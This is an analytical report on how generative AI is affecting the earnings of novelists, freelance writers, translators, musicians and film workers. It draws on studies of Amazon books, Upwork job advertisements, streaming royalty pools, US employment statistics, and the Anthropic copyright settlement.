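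Reimers and Waldfogel found that human-written books from 2023 to 2025 attracted about as many ratings as older ones, once they had adjusted for time on sale. If AI books were taking readers from human authors across Amazon, the number of ratings should have fallen. But losses limited to self-published romance and crime might not show up in an average across 30 categories that also includes the big publishing houses. Ratings also follow sales only loosely, with a correlation of about 0.6 seven months after release, and do not reflect price. A novelist who cuts her price from $4.99 to $2.99 and keeps all her readers gets the same number of ratings and much less money. The adjustment for time on sale is also largest, and so least certain, for the newest books.

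Neither study can show what human authors would have earned without generative models. Amazon's authors could use ChatGPT in every genre from the same day, so economists had no comparison group like the stock-image site's category closed to AI. The sales data also begin in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Writers' earnings in Britain had already been falling for well over a decade by then, so a further fall after 2023 could be part of the same decline.

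### Mistakes in detecting AI text

Both studies depend on Pangram to detect AI text. Its developers report that it wrongly flags 0.04% of human texts and misses 0.14% of AI texts. The risk of wrongly flagging any one human-written preview is therefore negligible, but checking only a short preview can miss AI text in later chapters.

Checking full texts can wrongly flag human-written books. Chakrabarty and colleagues split each book into many passages and counted it as having no AI text only if Pangram flagged none of them. If the 0.04% false-positive rate applied to each passage separately, a human-written novel of 250 passages would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one false flag, which would move it into the group with up to 25% AI text. Random errors could not move it into the AI-heavy group, which would take more than 60 false flags. Moving the 25% threshold changes the size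 of the AI-heavy group, but its share of revenue stays below its share of titles. With a threshold of 10%, AI-heavy books are 24.9% of titles and earn 15.2% of revenue. At 50%, they are 15.0% of titles and earn 7.1%.

Undetected AI text would be more serious, because it could produce the main finding by itself. People who publish AI novels for a living have a strong incentive to disguise them. If more of these novels escaped detection in 2025 than in 2023, the group of books with "no AI text" would contain a growing number of low-earning AI books, and its average revenue would fall even if no human novelist had lost income. The published error rates suggest that this effect is small, and Reimers and Waldfogel cite an independent test in which Pangram still detected AI text that other software had rewritten to look human. They also estimated the share of AI books without a detector, by assuming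 that every release above the 2022 monthly average was an AI book, and their estimate was close to the share that Pangram found.

Amazon could settle most of these doubts because it requires authors to disclose when AI generated a book's text, though not when they used AI only to help with their own writing. It does not show these disclosures to shoppers.

### Novelists' other income

Few of the novelists in the best-known British survey publish on Amazon in this way. The University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists between February and May 2025, 90% of whom worked with traditional publishing houses. About 100 of them (39%) said that generative AI had already hurt their income, though their losses may range from one small job to a livelihood, and 85% expected it to reduce their income in future. Like the illustrators' surveys, this one probably attracted people with complaints.

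*The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) reports that some of the novelists surveyed blamed competition from AI-generated books. Others had found imitations of their work on sale under their own names. Some complained of online reviews, apparently machine-written, that mixed up their characters and gave their books low ratings. Collett, who ran the survey, also told the university that copywriting and translation, which many novelists rely on, were "rapidly drying up".

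For a typical novelist, losing freelance work to AI could matter more than losing book sales. Someone who earns £5,000 a year from books and £12,000 from copywriting would lose £6,000 if the copywriting halved, which is more than they would lose if their books stopped selling altogether.

In Collett's survey of novelists, agents and publishing staff, 66% of respondents described romance writers as extremely threatened by AI, compared with 61% for thriller writers and 60% for crime writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues found a partly similar pattern, with AI-heavy books gaining places among the best-sellers fastest in romantic suspense, science fiction and crime.

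### Freelance writing and translation

Clients advertise jobs on freelance websites such as Upwork, and freelancers bid on them. Each job is a small commission. Economists noticed the effects of ChatGPT there first because the websites keep records of every advertisement.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises two studies of the first year or so after ChatGPT's release. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers in writing-related services got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less, so pay per job fell as well. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that advertisements for writing jobs fell by 30% compared with those for work that AI could not easily do. The two results are compatible, because an advertisement does not always lead to a hire. Clients with vague or tiny jobs may have been the first to try ChatGPT, and freelancers would have lost little when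 those advertisements disappeared. Both studies are now mainly historical, since they measured the effect of much weaker models.

Translators had a similar experience. A 2025 study by Teutloff and colleagues, described in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), found that demand for writing and translation fell sharply, most of all for short jobs. This is probably because a client can get a short translation from a model faster than they can advertise the job. Queen Mary University of London's *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI* also lists translation and language services among the trades that suffered more than others. Freelancers in that study reported lower earnings, and women reported greater losses than men.

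The most recent figures come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, job advertisements for content writing, such as blog posts and marketing copy, fell more than twice as fast as advertisements on Upwork overall. By the first half of 2026, content writing's share of all advertisements had fallen by almost a third in a year, from 1.84% to 1.27%. The early studies evidently captured only part of the decline.

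Meanwhile, people were using ChatGPT for a great deal of writing. Content and business writing made up about a quarter of the sampled conversations, which excluded schoolwork. Many clients probably now write their own blog posts with ChatGPT, but the report compares two separate sets of data, with no way to follow a client from one to the other. The pattern did not hold in 20 of the 63 kinds of work examined. Six gained share on Upwork even though they were relatively common on ChatGPT, and 14 lost share even though they were not. Advertisements also do not show what clients finally paid. OpenAI sells ChatGPT and Upwork earns money when clients hire people, so both companies have an interest in AI and freelancers prospering together.

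The report does find well-paid work for people who use AI, though little of it seems to be for writers. Clients offered about 52% more for fixed-price projects that involved AI than for other projects of the same kind in the same month. But the AI projects were bigger, and freelancers hired by the hour worked 41% more hours on them at rates only about 1.5% higher. Among AI-related advertisements, video production and marketing automation gained share between 2023 and 2025, while several kinds of writing lost it.

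A good reputation may not protect a freelance writer either. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) describes research in which top-rated freelancers in exposed occupations fared no better than the rest and may have fared worse, but the 2025 review reports that the losses of high-quality workers were not always statistically significant. On the stock-image site, by contrast, the weaker artists seem to have been the ones who left. Outstanding writers may be less protected because a client who wants a competent product description gains little from hiring one, and a model's version is good enough.

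Writers can use generative AI to work faster, but clients may then pay them less per job. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers on online platforms. Most used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market, though they tended to think it would replace other people. Their clients had the same tools and knew how long a job now took, so they based the price on the shorter time. Freelance writers in that position need more orders to earn the same, as do illustrators whose commissions have shrunk, but clients are advertising fewer writing jobs.

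## Musicians: streaming royalties and AI-generated tracks

Musicians who release their own recordings take a similar risk to self-published novelists. They pay for the recording, upload the songs and earn a royalty when people listen. But listeners on a streaming service pay a monthly subscription or hear advertisements instead of buying individual songs, and the service divides the money among the owners of everything they played. A musician's income therefore depends partly on how often people or machines play other tracks.

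### The pro-rata pool

Most streaming services put a fixed share of their revenue into a pro-rata pool and divide it according to each track's share of all streams:

track's payment = pool × (track's streams ÷ all streams)

Unlike the Kindle Unlimited fund, whose size Amazon sets each month, a music service's pool grows only when the service takes in more money.

Suppose a streaming service has £7 million in its royalty pool and counts 1 billion streams in a month. Each stream earns 0.7p, so a band with a million streams earns £7,000, though a band with a record label receives only part of that. At this rate, a solo musician who owns all the rights needs about 3.6 million streams a year to earn £25,000. The table shows how the band's earnings change if AI-generated tracks add enough streams to make up 2% of the total.

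| Case | Pool | Streams counted | Band earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tracks | £7.00m | 1,000.0m | £7,000 |
| AI tracks reach 2% of streams | £7.00m | 1,020.4m | £6,860 |
| The same, but the service removes the 85% of AI streams that are fraudulent | £7.00m | 1,003.1m | £6,979 |
| AI tracks reach 2% of streams, and new subscribers raise the pool by 3% | £7.21m | 1,020.4m | £7,066 |

In the second row, the band and every other act lose exactly 2% of their royalties, although nobody has played their music any less. Removing the fraudulent streams cuts the band's loss from £140 to £21. If AI music attracts new subscribers, the band can gain, as long as the royalty pool grows faster than total streams.

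These cases assume that the AI streams are added to the existing ones. If people play AI songs in place of human ones, the total stays at 1,000 million and each stream still earns 0.7p. Human musicians again lose 2% overall, but the loss is uneven. A pianist whose quiet pieces people play while studying might lose a third of her streams, while a famous band might lose none.

### Uploads and fraud

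The most detailed figures come from Deezer, a French streaming service that began using software to detect fully AI-generated tracks in early 2025, when it received about 10,000 a day. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* reports 30,000 a day in September 2025, 60,000 in January 2026 and 75,000 in April. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) puts the number at nearly 90,000 by October, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

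These tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams in October. The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reported the same range in April. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and it excludes the fraudulent streams it detects from the royalty calculation. If the 85% still holds, AI tracks receive between 0.15% and 0.5% of the pool, or £11 to £32 of the band's £7,000. If only half of their streams are fraudulent and AI tracks account for 3% of all streams, they receive 1.5%.

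A pro-rata pool attracts fraud because an account can draw out far more than it pays in. If a play counts after 30 seconds, a bot with a £10 subscription can log 2,880 plays a day, or 86,400 in a 30-day month, and earn £605 at 0.7p each. That many plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, so a fraudster would rather spread them over thousands of songs, which a music generator can supply within days. Under a different method, usually called user-centric payment, the service divides each subscriber's fee only among the tracks that subscriber played, so the bot could never earn back more than its £10.

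Musicians do not seem to have stopped uploading, but Deezer's figures are too rough to rule out that AI-generated tracks have led them to upload less. In August 2025, when AI tracks made up about 20% of uploads, the figures imply that Deezer received roughly 120,000 tracks a day that were not generated by AI. The shares it published for 2026 imply about 94,000 a day in January and 95,000 in April.

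### Whether listeners care

TIDAL, a smaller service, has published the best evidence that listeners ignore AI tracks. *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026) reports that about 27 million tracks, or 6.3% of TIDAL's catalogue, were fully AI-generated, and that 96% of these had no plays in three months. Unplayed tracks take nothing from the royalty pool because the formula counts streams. Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, told Michigan Public (2025) that his team had wondered whether the uploads were a new musical scene or whether young people were switching to AI music, but found no sign of either. He described much of the material as essentially spam.

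TIDAL's 96% figure would be more informative next to the same figure for human-made tracks, many of which also go unplayed. TIDAL published the figure to justify deleting the AI-generated tracks.

People who expect AI-generated tracks to take much of the royalty pool from human musicians can argue that streaming services are keeping the AI share low. Deezer has left AI tracks out of its recommendations since 2025, so its subscribers rarely come across them by accident. On Spotify, where AI acts had a better chance of being heard, the Velvet Sundown gained more than 850,000 monthly listeners soon after it appeared in June 2025. Its self-described creator admitted a month later that the band was entirely AI-generated, according to *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a paper published by Duke University. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of people could not tell two AI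 songs from a human one.

More uploads also mean more chances of a popular song. If only one AI track in 100,000 found a real audience, 90,000 uploads a day would still produce about 330 popular songs a year. A musician who spends a week on each song cannot compete on volume.

Deezer (2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, although 74% of streaming users in a survey thought they had none. The 57% could arise even if AI tracks were a small share of saved music. If everyone had saved 500 songs, and AI songs were scattered among them at random, about one saved song in 600 would have to be AI-generated to produce that figure. The share would be higher if some people had saved a great many AI songs.

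The evidence so far suggests that AI tracks take little from the royalty pool. This depends on services continuing to catch fake plays and keep the tracks out of recommendations. Moussallam's team acknowledged that its software recognises only certain generators' output and that people can get around it.

Some musicians lose more than average because uploaders impersonate them. TIDAL removed over 65,000 AI tracks that it suspected of impersonating artists by name. A fake song on a real singer's profile diverts her fans' streams and may damage her reputation with them.

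### Rules on labelling and payment

The three services with the clearest rules treat AI music very differently.

| Service | How it identifies AI music | What it does | Royalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIDAL | Detection software | Deletes fully AI-generated tracks, starting on 9 December 2026 | None |
| Deezer | Detection software | Labels them and keeps them out of recommendations | Normal, except on fake streams |
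| Spotify | Artists' disclosures and its own review of profiles | Labels AI-generated artist identities and keeps them out of recommendations by default | Normal, except on fake streams |

TIDAL at first labelled AI tracks and paid nothing for them, but AI uploads kept rising until they made up 43% of deliveries over 90 days. Deezer also decided in July 2026 to delete AI tracks that uploaders had promoted with fake plays or that nobody had played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

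Spotify applies its "AI Persona" label to artist profiles whose name and pictures appear to represent a person who does not exist. Spotify explains that the label concerns the artist's public identity, not how the music was made. Someone who uploads hundreds of generated songs under his own name and photograph is therefore not an AI Persona, though Spotify's separate spam filter may catch him. Houghton (2026) reports in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* that Spotify kept 50 million tracks out of its recommendations in 2026.

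Spotify announced in September 2025 that it had deleted 75 million spam tracks of every kind, including duplicates and artificially short tracks. Giella (2026), in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*, describes them all as AI tracks. Giella also reports that Apple Music relies on suppliers to disclose their use of AI, YouTube requires uploaders to do so, and Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, banned AI songs in January 2026.

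Some musicians want every service to stop paying for AI tracks. Gust Moons, who works in artist management and for record labels, argues in Hypebot's *Mark My Words* (2026) that royalties should reward the people who wrote, performed and invested in a recording, and that someone who types a prompt does none of this. Refusing to pay would help other musicians only if the service also left AI streams out of the total stream count. Otherwise, in the £7 million example, the service would keep £140,000 a month and the band would still earn £6,860.

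Stricter rules also make mistakes more harmful. The company that supplies TIDAL's detector says its false positive rate is below 0.02%. TIDAL's catalogue must hold about 400 million tracks that are not fully AI-generated, so even that rate could mean up to 80,000 wrongly flagged recordings. A musician whose track is wrongly flagged on Deezer loses recommendations and gets a misleading label, but on TIDAL she could lose all her income from the track.

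### A forecast for 2028

The most widely quoted estimate is that generative AI will put 24% of musicians' revenue at risk by 2028. It comes from a study commissioned by CISAC, the international federation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other authors. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI* (2024) puts the cumulative loss in music at €10 billion over five years.

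PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) is based on market data and on interviews and workshops with about 50 people from the music and film industries. The consultancy identified the main uses of AI-generated work, then estimated how much of each market they would win by 2028 and how much of that would come out of human creators' income. It built and checked its assumptions with CISAC and the authors' societies, which campaign for tighter rules on AI. The 24% estimate therefore reflects the informed opinion of people with an interest in the result, and it assumes that governments do not change the rules.

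The forecast is that AI-generated music will account for about 20% of streaming services' revenue by 2028, and about 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which license ready-made recordings. Under a pro-rata pool, which divides royalties in proportion to streams, AI-generated tracks would need about 20% of streams to earn 20% of revenue. They made up 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer in October 2026, roughly halfway through the forecast period. To get from 2% to 20%, their share would have to grow tenfold in just over two years. It stayed in the same range between April and October while daily uploads rose by a fifth.

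Deezer may not be typical. Spotify began keeping AI Personas out of its recommendations only in the autumn of 2026, so its AI share may be higher. Listeners may also spend time with AI music elsewhere. PMP Strategy noted that users of Suno, a music generator, were making about 860,000 tracks a day by July 2024, nearly ten times as many as Deezer now receives. When users listen to their own tracks on Suno, that listening does not appear in any streaming service's figures. It does not reduce the royalty pool that musicians share unless those users cancel their streaming subscriptions. On the available figures, the streaming half of the forecast looks much too high, and the library half remains untested.

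Other organisations have nevertheless repeated the forecast. In February 2026 UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, warned in a report covering more than 120 countries that music creators could lose 24% of their revenue by 2028, and film and television creators 21%. UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* does not mention CISAC, but both percentages and the date match CISAC's study. CISAC described the revenue as "at risk", whereas UN News wrote that creators "could see" the fall. Deezer, which took part in the study, also quotes the figure, as nearly 25% of creators' revenue. The three organisations are repeating one estimate.

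### Library music, studio work, lessons and concerts

Library music is the musical equivalent of a stock image. A producer who needs 30 seconds of cheerful guitar for an advertisement pays for a ready-made recording, and the composer receives a fee or a share of the licence. The buyer wants a mood and a clear legal right to use the track, and seldom cares who played it, so the 60% projected for music libraries is easier to believe than the 20% for streaming. Human artists on the stock-image site lost sales to AI images, and composers of library music don't appear to be better protected.

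Session musicians are also vulnerable. They earn a fee for playing or singing on other people's recordings, so each job is a small commission. A songwriter who once hired a singer for a demo, a rough version for record companies, can now generate the voice. Engineers who mix and master recordings also face competition from generative models, and a musician who saves a mixing fee by using AI may be taking it from another musician. Goldmedia's *AI and Music*, a study for the German and French authors' societies, surveyed music creators about their use of AI in writing, recording, editing, mixing, mastering and marketing.

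Listeners seem more accepting of AI as a production tool than of fully generated songs. In Deezer's 2026 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 45% thought it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks, while 54% thought it unacceptable for that artist to make a whole track with little human involvement. Public disapproval is therefore less likely to protect the incomes of sound engineers than those of singers.

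Surveys confirm that some creators have lost such work, but they don't show how many of them are musicians. Creative Boom's *Brave New World* describes a January 2026 report by creators' organisations, including the Independent Society of Musicians. The report drew on evidence from more than 10,000 people and found that clients had cancelled commissions. Those who gave evidence included illustrators, writers and photographers, so losses in those trades could account for much of the result. The report was also part of a campaign for regulation. In Deezer's survey, 69% of people thought that fully AI-generated music threatens artists' livelihoods, but this is a measure of opinion, and most of them presumably don't have access to musicians' accounts.

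Income from teaching and concerts should be much safer than streaming royalties. Parents pay for piano lessons so that their child learns to play, and a generated sonata doesn't teach that. Concert audiences pay to be in the same room as the performer. Concert income is also spread among more musicians than recording income, because each hall has a limited number of seats.

Teaching and live performance can still suffer indirectly. Session players who lose studio jobs may look for pupils and bookings instead, which would push down fees for everyone already doing that work. New bands also rely on streaming to find the people who later buy tickets. If thousands of generated songs make a band harder to discover, it may lose only a few pounds in royalties but sell far fewer tickets. When American musicians refused to make records in the 1940s, they feared losing live work because bars with jukeboxes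 had less need for bands.

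## Artists in US employment and earnings statistics

Many artists report in surveys that they have lost work to generative AI, but US earnings statistics show no clear fall in their pay. This is partly because the surveys and the statistics cover different places and times. The surveys in which 46% of illustrators and 39% of novelists reported losses are British and date from 2025 and 2026, while the main study of American artists' pay stops in 2024.

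Government statistics cover only part of what artists earn. Employers report the jobs and wages on their payrolls, which leaves out the self-employed. Household surveys include freelancers but reach few artists, so their estimates for any one artistic occupation are rough.

### Pay in exposed occupations

In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, the economist Makridis (2026) used both kinds of data for 2017 to 2024. He ranked artistic occupations by exposure, the share of their tasks that generative models could perform or speed up. A high score does not necessarily mean that AI will replace the occupation, since tasks that a model only helps with, such as drafting an arrangement with a composer, count as much as tasks it could do alone.

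Makridis gives some of the scores in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, an article for the polling company Gallup. Music directors and composers score about 0.70, special effects artists and animators 0.54, and art directors, producers and disc jockeys near 0.50. Actors score 0.18 and dancers 0.04.

He then used difference-in-differences to test whether pay in more exposed occupations diverged from pay in less exposed ones after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the payroll data, the estimated effect was slightly positive but not statistically significant. In the household data, artists in more exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023, and part of that gain faded in 2024.

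"The standard errors were high," Makridis says in *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026). An imprecise estimate near zero is good evidence against a collapse in pay, but it doesn't rule out a moderate fall. The payroll figures also lag. The Bureau of Labor Statistics combines three years of employers' answers in each annual estimate, so its 2024 figures partly describe wages from before ChatGPT.

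Makridis found less stable results for employment. In some versions of the analysis, employment grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations in 2023, but the differences were modest and did not appear in other versions. Events unrelated to AI could have affected this comparison in either direction. Theatres were still rehiring dancers and actors after the pandemic, which would make the more exposed occupations look worse by comparison, while the Hollywood strikes of 2023 put many actors out of work, which would make those occupations look better.

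Working hours changed more clearly than pay, rising in the more exposed occupations from 2022 and staying high through 2024. Longer hours can lower hourly pay even when annual pay rises. If an animator's annual pay rises by 1%, from $50,000 to $50,500, while her hours rise by 5%, from 1,800 to 1,890, her hourly pay falls from $27.78 to $26.72. In an article for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis suggests that artists may be producing more drafts and variations without yet earning more for them. But OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so something else must have started the rise in hours. If exposed occupations were already following a different trend from other occupations, the pay comparison is less reliable too.

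Another weakness of the exposure scores is that they measure what large language models can do, while illustrators compete mainly with image generators. An occupation that involves little writing could have a low score and still lose many commissions, and Makridis's method would count it among the occupations that AI barely affects.

### Jobs in film, publishing and broadcasting

Industry job counts are more recent and much gloomier. In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, Politano (2026) calculated that American creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. He found losses of similar size and length only in the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and there is no general recession now. Film and sound recording accounted for nearly half the lost jobs, and publishing for more than 70,000.

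Richard Florida, who coined the term "creative class", told Fortune he was not sure that Politano's numbers were right. Fortune's own count, in Gioino (2026), *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout*, is close to them, at about 189,000 jobs lost. Film and sound recording lost 120,000 between August 2022 and August 2026, a fall of 27%, and broadcasting and streaming lost 29,000. The two counts differ mainly on publishing, where Gioino found a loss of 40,000, but her publishing figures stop in 2025.

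The starting date matters more than the total. The table uses monthly figures for film and video production, excluding cinemas, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026).

| Month | Jobs | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 244,800 | Last month before the pandemic |
| October 2022 | 289,100 | Peak of the streaming boom |
| January 2023 | 233,400 | ChatGPT two months old, no strike yet |
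| October 2023 | 204,100 | Actors on strike |
| February 2024 | 232,800 | Work resumed |
| February 2026 | 185,200 | Latest month in the series |

Production lost about 104,000 jobs after its peak, but more than half of them were gone by January 2023, too early for generative models to be the cause. Employment is about 60,000 below its February 2020 level. AI is a plausible cause mainly of the loss of about 48,000 jobs in the two years after the strikes, when employment fell from 232,800 to 185,200.

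The latest figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* show a small recovery in jobs across the sector, including cinemas, from 324,600 in August 2026 to 328,400 in October. The unemployment rate among people who had last worked in the sector rose from 7.9% in July to 19.3% in October. Payrolls fell by less than 1% over the same months, so the size of the rise is probably partly due to the small number of film workers in the household survey.

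### Other causes of the job losses

Besides AI, Politano names consolidation in Hollywood, production moving abroad and the popularity of social media creators as causes of the losses, and each would affect artists differently. When two studios merge, the new owner may cut accountants and marketing staff as well as people who make films. When a studio shoots a series in another country, American camera crews lose the work even if the studio uses no AI. When viewers move from television to YouTube, some of the money goes to self-employed creators. The payroll count then falls, although part of the income has only moved to a different artist.

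Shoot days in Los Angeles fell 46%, from 36,792 in 2022 to 19,694 in 2025, according to Gioino. This fits the view that American crews have less to film. If studios had mainly used AI to make the same films with smaller crews, shoot days should have fallen less. AI could also reduce filming, since a generated scene needs no location, but that is unlikely to explain much of a decline that began in 2023.

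Politano's best evidence for an effect of AI is that every digital part of the media industry he examined has lost jobs, while in-person entertainment has grown. Gioino puts the gain in performing arts and spectator sports at about 67,000 jobs over four years. Companies in the shrinking industries are also more likely to use AI. According to Census Bureau figures in Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), 43% of film and sound recording businesses and 46% of publishers used it, compared with 20% of all American businesses.

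But social media would produce the same contrast, since short videos compete with television much more than with a concert. Theatres and sports venues were also still recovering from the pandemic in 2022, so some of their growth was a return to normal. Cinemas, where people also gather in person, had slightly fewer jobs in February 2026 than in August 2022.

California's creative industries have lost about 114,000 jobs since late 2022, and Otis College, an art school in Los Angeles, concludes that AI is not responsible. Its researchers estimated how many jobs the state would have lost if each industry there had followed its national trend, and found that this explained half the fall. They attributed the other 57,000 to conditions in California, such as high costs. They also found that the state's industries most exposed to AI had not done worse than the others relative to the rest of the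 country.

This method separates job losses by place, not by cause. If AI cut the same share of animation jobs in every state, the researchers would count those losses in the half they attribute to national industry trends, and California would look no worse than other states. Their analysis therefore mostly rules out that Californian companies replaced people with AI faster than companies elsewhere.

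They also found that the occupations most exposed to AI, including writers, artists and software developers, had grown since 2022. This is better evidence against large losses, but it comes from household data, which still count an animator as employed if they lose a studio job and take on occasional freelance work.

Otis College concluded that AI is replacing tasks and not workers, and none of the more than 20 creative workers it interviewed described AI taking over an entire role. But one video editor said, "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore," and added that management had recommended AI tools. The company may have stopped hiring assistants without dismissing anyone, and interviews about lost work would not include people who were never hired.

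Other interviewees hid their use of AI for fear of seeming expendable. Politano notes that media companies are equally secretive because they fear a public backlash and want to protect their copyrights. Researchers therefore can't easily check whether the companies that adopted AI are the ones that cut jobs.

### Artists missing from the figures

Official earnings figures for artists can look high because they leave out artists who lose work. The National Endowment for the Arts' *Artists and Other Cultural Workers* (2025) reports that American artists had median earnings of $70,170 in 2023, 15% more than full-time workers in general. That median covers only artists who worked at least 35 hours a week for at least 50 weeks of the year, so it excludes an illustrator who went three weeks without work.

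Median pay can rise when the lowest-paid people leave. If a studio employs five animators at $50,000, $60,000, $70,000, $90,000 and $110,000, the median is $70,000. If it dismisses the two lowest-paid, the median becomes $90,000, although nobody has had a raise. Adobe's *Economic state of creative professions* shows that median pay for special effects artists and animators rose by 17.4% in real terms between 2015 and 2025, while pay for fine artists fell by 12.1%. The animators' gain could reflect higher demand, fewer juniors or both, and most of that decade came before generative AI.

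*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), a Stanford study of workers in general, found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where AI mainly automates tasks and grew in those where it mainly assists people. The declines remained after the study controlled for shocks that affected all of a company's staff. If the same is happening to young illustrators or animators, an average across all ages would partly conceal it.

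Freelance income is the largest gap in these statistics. According to Data USA's *Artists & related workers*, nearly half of the 182,000 people in that occupation in 2024 worked in the industry of independent artists, writers and performers. The earnings series from the government's main household survey excludes all self-employed people, according to the notes in *Employed full time*, a page on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data site. The series is therefore unaffected when a freelance illustrator loses half her commissions.

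Tax records that follow the same people over time would settle much of the disagreement, and Denmark has administrative records of this kind. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand (2026)* describes a study in which Humlum and Vestergaard linked workers' answers about chatbot use to those records and found no effect on earnings or hours. Their estimates were precise, unlike Makridis's, but they did not study artists specifically. Their method would also count an illustrator who never uses a chatbot but loses clients to one as unaffected.

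A study of American artists would need to start with everyone who reported income from art before 2022 and keep following those who later gave up art. It would also need to record self-employment income separately from wages, so that an animator who left a studio to freelance was not counted as having stopped earning.

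## Payments for using artists' work to train models

Companies train generative models on books, pictures and recordings that other people made, and most of those people have not been paid. The largest payment so far is $1.5 billion from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to authors and publishers whose books it copied from pirate websites. Payments like this could replace some of the income that artists lose to AI, if companies have to keep making them and not too many people share the money.

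### The Anthropic settlement

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In 2024 it began buying printed books instead, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that using their books to train the models was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. He ruled that scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated books and settled in August 2025.

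Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. The court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) states that it covers 482,460 books, of which authors or publishers claimed 440,490. *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), on Writer Beware, a blog that warns writers about scams, gives the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation of what remains for claimants.

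| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for running the settlement | −$18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three authors who sued | −$45,000 |
| Left for authors and publishers | $1,377,538,692 |
| Per claimed book | $3,127 |

The lawyers first asked for 20% of the fund, or $300 million. The judge gave them 6.8%, which added about $450 to the payment for each book.

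Most authors receive half of the $3,127. Novels, general non-fiction and university press books default to an equal split between author and publisher, according to *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide by the American writers' organisation the Authors Guild. Textbook authors receive whatever their contracts provide, and authors who own all the rights, such as self-published novelists, keep the whole sum. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, which Writer Beware estimates are worth about $21 million to the publisher. Many authors resent the publishers' share because they think the piracy hurt them more than their publishers.

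The first instalment, $2,203.56 a book, was due in the week of 23 November 2026. The rest depends on Anthropic's last payment into the fund, which it must make within 30 days of its stock market flotation in mid-November.

The settlement leaves out most of the world's authors. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. It also had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. American law allows statutory damages, which range from $750 a work to $150,000 for wilful infringement, only for works registered in time. Several Italian publishers asked the judge to widen the list, and she refused. Some American authors missed out because their publishers forgot to register their books, and Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for that mistake.

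Authors whose books are not on the list can still sue, but they would not get fixed damages and would have to prove how much the copying cost them or how much Anthropic earned from it. Another 350 rights holders, with 1,802 books between them, left the settlement, and about 100 of these authors and publishers have filed their own lawsuits.

### Two months' income

An author's half of the payment for one book is about £1,200 at $1.30 to the pound, or two months' income for a British writer earning the median of £7,000 a year. An author with five eligible books would receive about £6,000, or ten months' income.

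Every book on the list earns the same amount, regardless of how many copies it sold. The money therefore reaches ordinary writers much more evenly than royalties do, but they receive it only once. Veltman (2026) reports in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that some authors call it small compensation for a large and continuing threat.

The settlement also gives AI companies little reason to pay authors again, because it penalises piracy rather than training. Anthropic says it used none of the pirated files to train its commercially released models. If Alsup's view of the law prevails, a company can buy a second-hand copy of a novel, scan it and train on it without paying the author anything. If it buys a new £10 paperback, an author on an 8% royalty earns 80p.

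In exchange for the money, authors gave up only their claims over past copying. They can still sue over Claude's output or anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025.

### Licences

Some AI companies have paid for permission. Anthropic considered doing so in 2024 and asked major publishers about licences, but it let the conversations lapse and bought printed books instead. Later that year HarperCollins offered some of its non-fiction authors a deal with a technology company, which each author could accept or decline. It was worth $5,000 a title for three years, and the author would get half, or about $833 a year. The author's $2,500 total is more than the half-share from the Anthropic settlement.

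In 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued the AI music companies Suno and Udio. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. The settlements included licences for new services. The labels promised that artists could choose whether to take part, but did not announce the amounts or how they would divide the money.

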